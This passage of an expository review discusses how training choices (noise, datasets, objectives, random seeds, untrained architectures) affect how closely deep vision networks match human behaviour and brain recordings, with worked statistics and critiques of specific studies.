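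Training a network only on noisy images lowered its accuracy on clear ones, but mixing in clear images avoided this. The researchers gave VGG-19 further training on clear images and both kinds of noise. A comparison network got the same amount of further training, but only on clear images, so extra training on the 16 categories could not explain the result. The noise-trained network recognized images in both kinds of noise better than any of the 20 people and, like people, did better with pixel noise than with blotches.

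Jang and colleagues also compared people and networks on individual images, because outperforming people does not show that a network works as they do. Twenty people watched each photograph emerge slowly from pixel noise and stopped it when they recognised the object. The points at which they recognised the images had a correlation of 0.24 with those of the comparison network and 0.53 with those of the noise-trained one. The correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.94. Squared, these correlations give the share of variance explained, about 6%, 28% and 88%. Noise training thus removed a substantial part of the difference between the network and people, but most of it remained.

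From its fourth convolutional layer onwards, the noise-trained network also matched brain scans better than the comparison network did. Two-thirds of the images shown in the scanner contained the kinds of noise it had trained on, which put the comparison network at a disadvantage.

Jang and colleagues speculate that people acquire some of their robustness through experience, and cite evidence that children get better at recognising objects in pixel noise between the ages of three and five. The experiment shows that training on noise can produce part of the human pattern in a network. But people rarely see pixel noise, while the network was trained on the same kind of noise used in the test. In another test, a version of the network trained on artificial noise was better at recognising vehicles in bad weather. Training a network on photographs of rain, snow and fog and then testing it on pixel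 noise would come closer to human experience.

### Changing the photographs or the objective

ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 120 breeds of dog but no category for people. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning*, asked whether categories closer to human interests would produce more human-like networks. Their dataset, ecoset, has 1.5 million images in 565 categories. For the categories, they chose concrete nouns that are common in film and television subtitles, such as "man", "woman" and "child".

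They trained two architectures, AlexNet and a ten-layer network called vNet, on each collection, with ten random seeds per condition. They used RSA without reweighting to compare the networks with higher visual areas in two sets of brain scans. Training on ecoset raised the share of explainable variance that the last layers accounted for by up to 13 percentage points for AlexNet and 17 for vNet on the first set of scans, and by up to 12 and 9 points on the second. Networks trained on ecoset also matched people's judgements of object similarity more closely. In early visual areas, neither collection had a consistent advantage.

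The collections also differ in how many categories and images they contain. When the researchers trimmed both to the same numbers, vNet still matched the scans better after training on ecoset. But ecoset also has broader categories and different photographs, and either could explain the result. To isolate the effect of broader categories, researchers could train two groups of networks on the same photographs of dogs, using the label "dog" for one group and the breed for the other.

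The training objective is equally hard to isolate, because different objectives usually come with different image alterations. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* separates the two by comparing three versions of AlexNet: one self-supervised, one trained on labels with fewer alterations, and one trained on labels with the same alterations as the self-supervised network. The extra alterations alone did not improve predictions of mouse neurons, so the self-supervised network probably predicted them better because of its objective. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had used the same kind of control to study shape bias and reached the opposite conclusion, that the alterations mattered and the absence of labels probably did not. Which factor matters therefore depends on what researchers measure.

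Researchers cannot always control for each difference in training. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compares differently trained versions of a convolutional architecture, but cannot determine whether the amount of data or the loss made the processing change more smoothly from layer to layer.

### Eight versions of DINOv3

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, varied network size, amount of training and image type within one family of networks. They trained eight versions of DINOv3 from random weights and used regression to predict brain scans of people looking at natural scenes, as well as magnetic recordings that track brain activity over time.

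Training had a large effect. For the largest network, which has seven billion weights, the average correlation with the brain scans rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. It gained half of its final score in about the first 2% of training. Size had a small effect in four networks that trained on the same 1.7 billion images:

| Weights | Average correlation with brain scans |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
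| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The largest network's 0.09 is below all four of these figures, so either the researchers calculated its average differently or the benefit of size does not extend to this network.

To study the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of 300 million weights on ten million images each. One received everyday photographs, one satellite images and one microscope images of cells. All three became better at predicting brain activity during training, but the one trained on everyday photographs did best, even in V1. The researchers suggest that this is because people's brains have adapted to similar scenes. But the test images were also everyday scenes, which put the other two networks at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on such images. Scanning people while they look at satellite images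 would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Ten million images is also less than 1% of the full training set. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone did not learn the short-range attention that appeared with more data, so differences between small training sets may not hold for large ones.

The networks predicted areas near V1 early in training and areas towards the front of the brain later. Across the areas studied, the correlation between distance from V1 and the time a network took to reach half its final score was 0.91. The areas that took longest also tend to grow most between infancy and adulthood, and Raugel and colleagues suggest that networks may partly model how human vision develops. However, the experimenters controlled the amount of training, not the properties of the brain. Growth, thickness and distance from V1 vary together across these areas, so the correlations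 cannot show which of them, if any, is relevant.

### Networks that differ only by chance

Raugel and colleagues trained only one network for each combination of size and images. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) show why this can be a problem. They trained ten convolutional networks on the same small photographs in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten reached similar accuracy, between 84.4% and 85.9%.

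The researchers then listed the dissimilarities between all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 test images for each network and compared the lists. If r is the correlation between two networks' lists, then

consistency = r²

Consistency was high in the first layer but fell to 44% in the last, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. Changing the random seed made about as much difference as training on entirely different photographs of the same categories. In a second architecture, consistency fell to 71%. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, it was lowest in a late layer, at 62%.

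The similarities between categories were mostly consistent across networks, which differed mainly in how they arranged images within a category. This makes sense because the loss rewards a network for separating cats from dogs but not for placing a black cat closer to a grey cat than to a white one. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised consistency in the last layer from 44% to about 65%.

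Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and testing a group of them. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 between seeds, and two training methods differ by 0.02 on average. With n networks per method, the standard error of the difference is

0.02 × √(2/n)

With one network per condition, the standard error of the difference is 0.028, which is larger than the difference itself. With ten per condition, it falls to 0.009, and the difference becomes detectable. Testing more people or more images does not solve the problem, because it only measures the same two networks more precisely.

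Researchers who rely on networks that others have trained may be unable to compare several random seeds. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* acknowledges that only one network was available for each training task. It notes that the best predictions of V4 came from early or middle layers, where seeds matter less, and that comparing groups of related tasks gives some protection against chance differences.

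### Untrained networks

If a network with random weights predicts brain activity as well as a trained one, the learned features cannot explain the score. Truzzi and Cusack compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet with activity in IT in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (2020), and concluded that architecture contributed more than learned weights. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) compared dozens of wide untrained networks with recordings from monkeys and people. Some convolutional designs came close to the scores of well-known trained networks, according to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*.

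Kuhn et al. (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, used an automatic search to find architectures that match the brain well with random weights. The best ones matched the brain better than trained classifiers did. But the search selected architectures by how well they matched brain data, so that data shaped the networks even though their weights were untrained.

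The design of a convolutional network suits the spatial structure of images even before training. Hermann and Lampinen decoded shape, texture and colour from untrained networks, and a regression can use the same information to predict neural responses. A good score for an untrained network therefore suggests that much of what the score measures is available without learning, but it does not show that the network can recognise anything.

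Some of the evidence also depends on how researchers process the brain scans. Leutenegger had reported that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one, but *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced that result to a processing choice. Each voxel, a small block of tissue in a scan, has its own typical level of response, and these levels form a profile that all images share. If the profile stays in the data, the dissimilarities in RSA mostly reflect how strongly V1 responds to each image overall, which depends largely on contrast. The untrained network's dissimilarities depended on overall response strength even more than the trained network's did.

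Removing the shared profile reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset, the untrained network led in none of 28 analyses after standard processing. With the profile left in, it led by 0.116 and was ahead for all eight people. Leutenegger had predicted this lead before running the analysis, which makes the explanation more convincing, although 24 of the study's 88 advance predictions failed. With regression instead of RSA, the trained network was ahead in both datasets.

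These results mainly concern V1 and a small network trained on tiny images, so they do not refute the claims about IT. But they do show that the V1 scores had little to do with object recognition. Under regression, a simple description of each image's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than every network tested.

### Choosing what to measure

Even a carefully controlled training experiment can miss the effect of training if its outcome measure is a brain score. Hermann and Lampinen trained some networks to report both the easy and the difficult cue in lists of zeros and ones. In RSA, these networks closely resembled networks trained on the easy cue alone. The two groups might therefore receive nearly equal brain scores, although only one had learned the difficult cue.

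Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for dimensions, meaning directions in which a network's activations vary, that recur across networks trained on natural images with different architectures, tasks and training data. The shared dimensions matched brain scans best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed its similarity to the brain as measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA). This could mean that brains and networks share a small core of representations that many kinds of training produce. The result also means that RSA scores may barely reflect the features that a particular kind of training adds.

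An experiment on a specific effect can be more informative than a score for how well a network matches brain scans. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* examined how networks represent objects that look like animals. One hypothesis was that training AlexNet on ecoset, which has more natural categories, would give it the human bias towards treating such objects as animals. But the pattern of similarities among its representations looked strikingly like that of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, even though ecoset had improved the scores when Mehrer and colleagues compared networks with brain scans.
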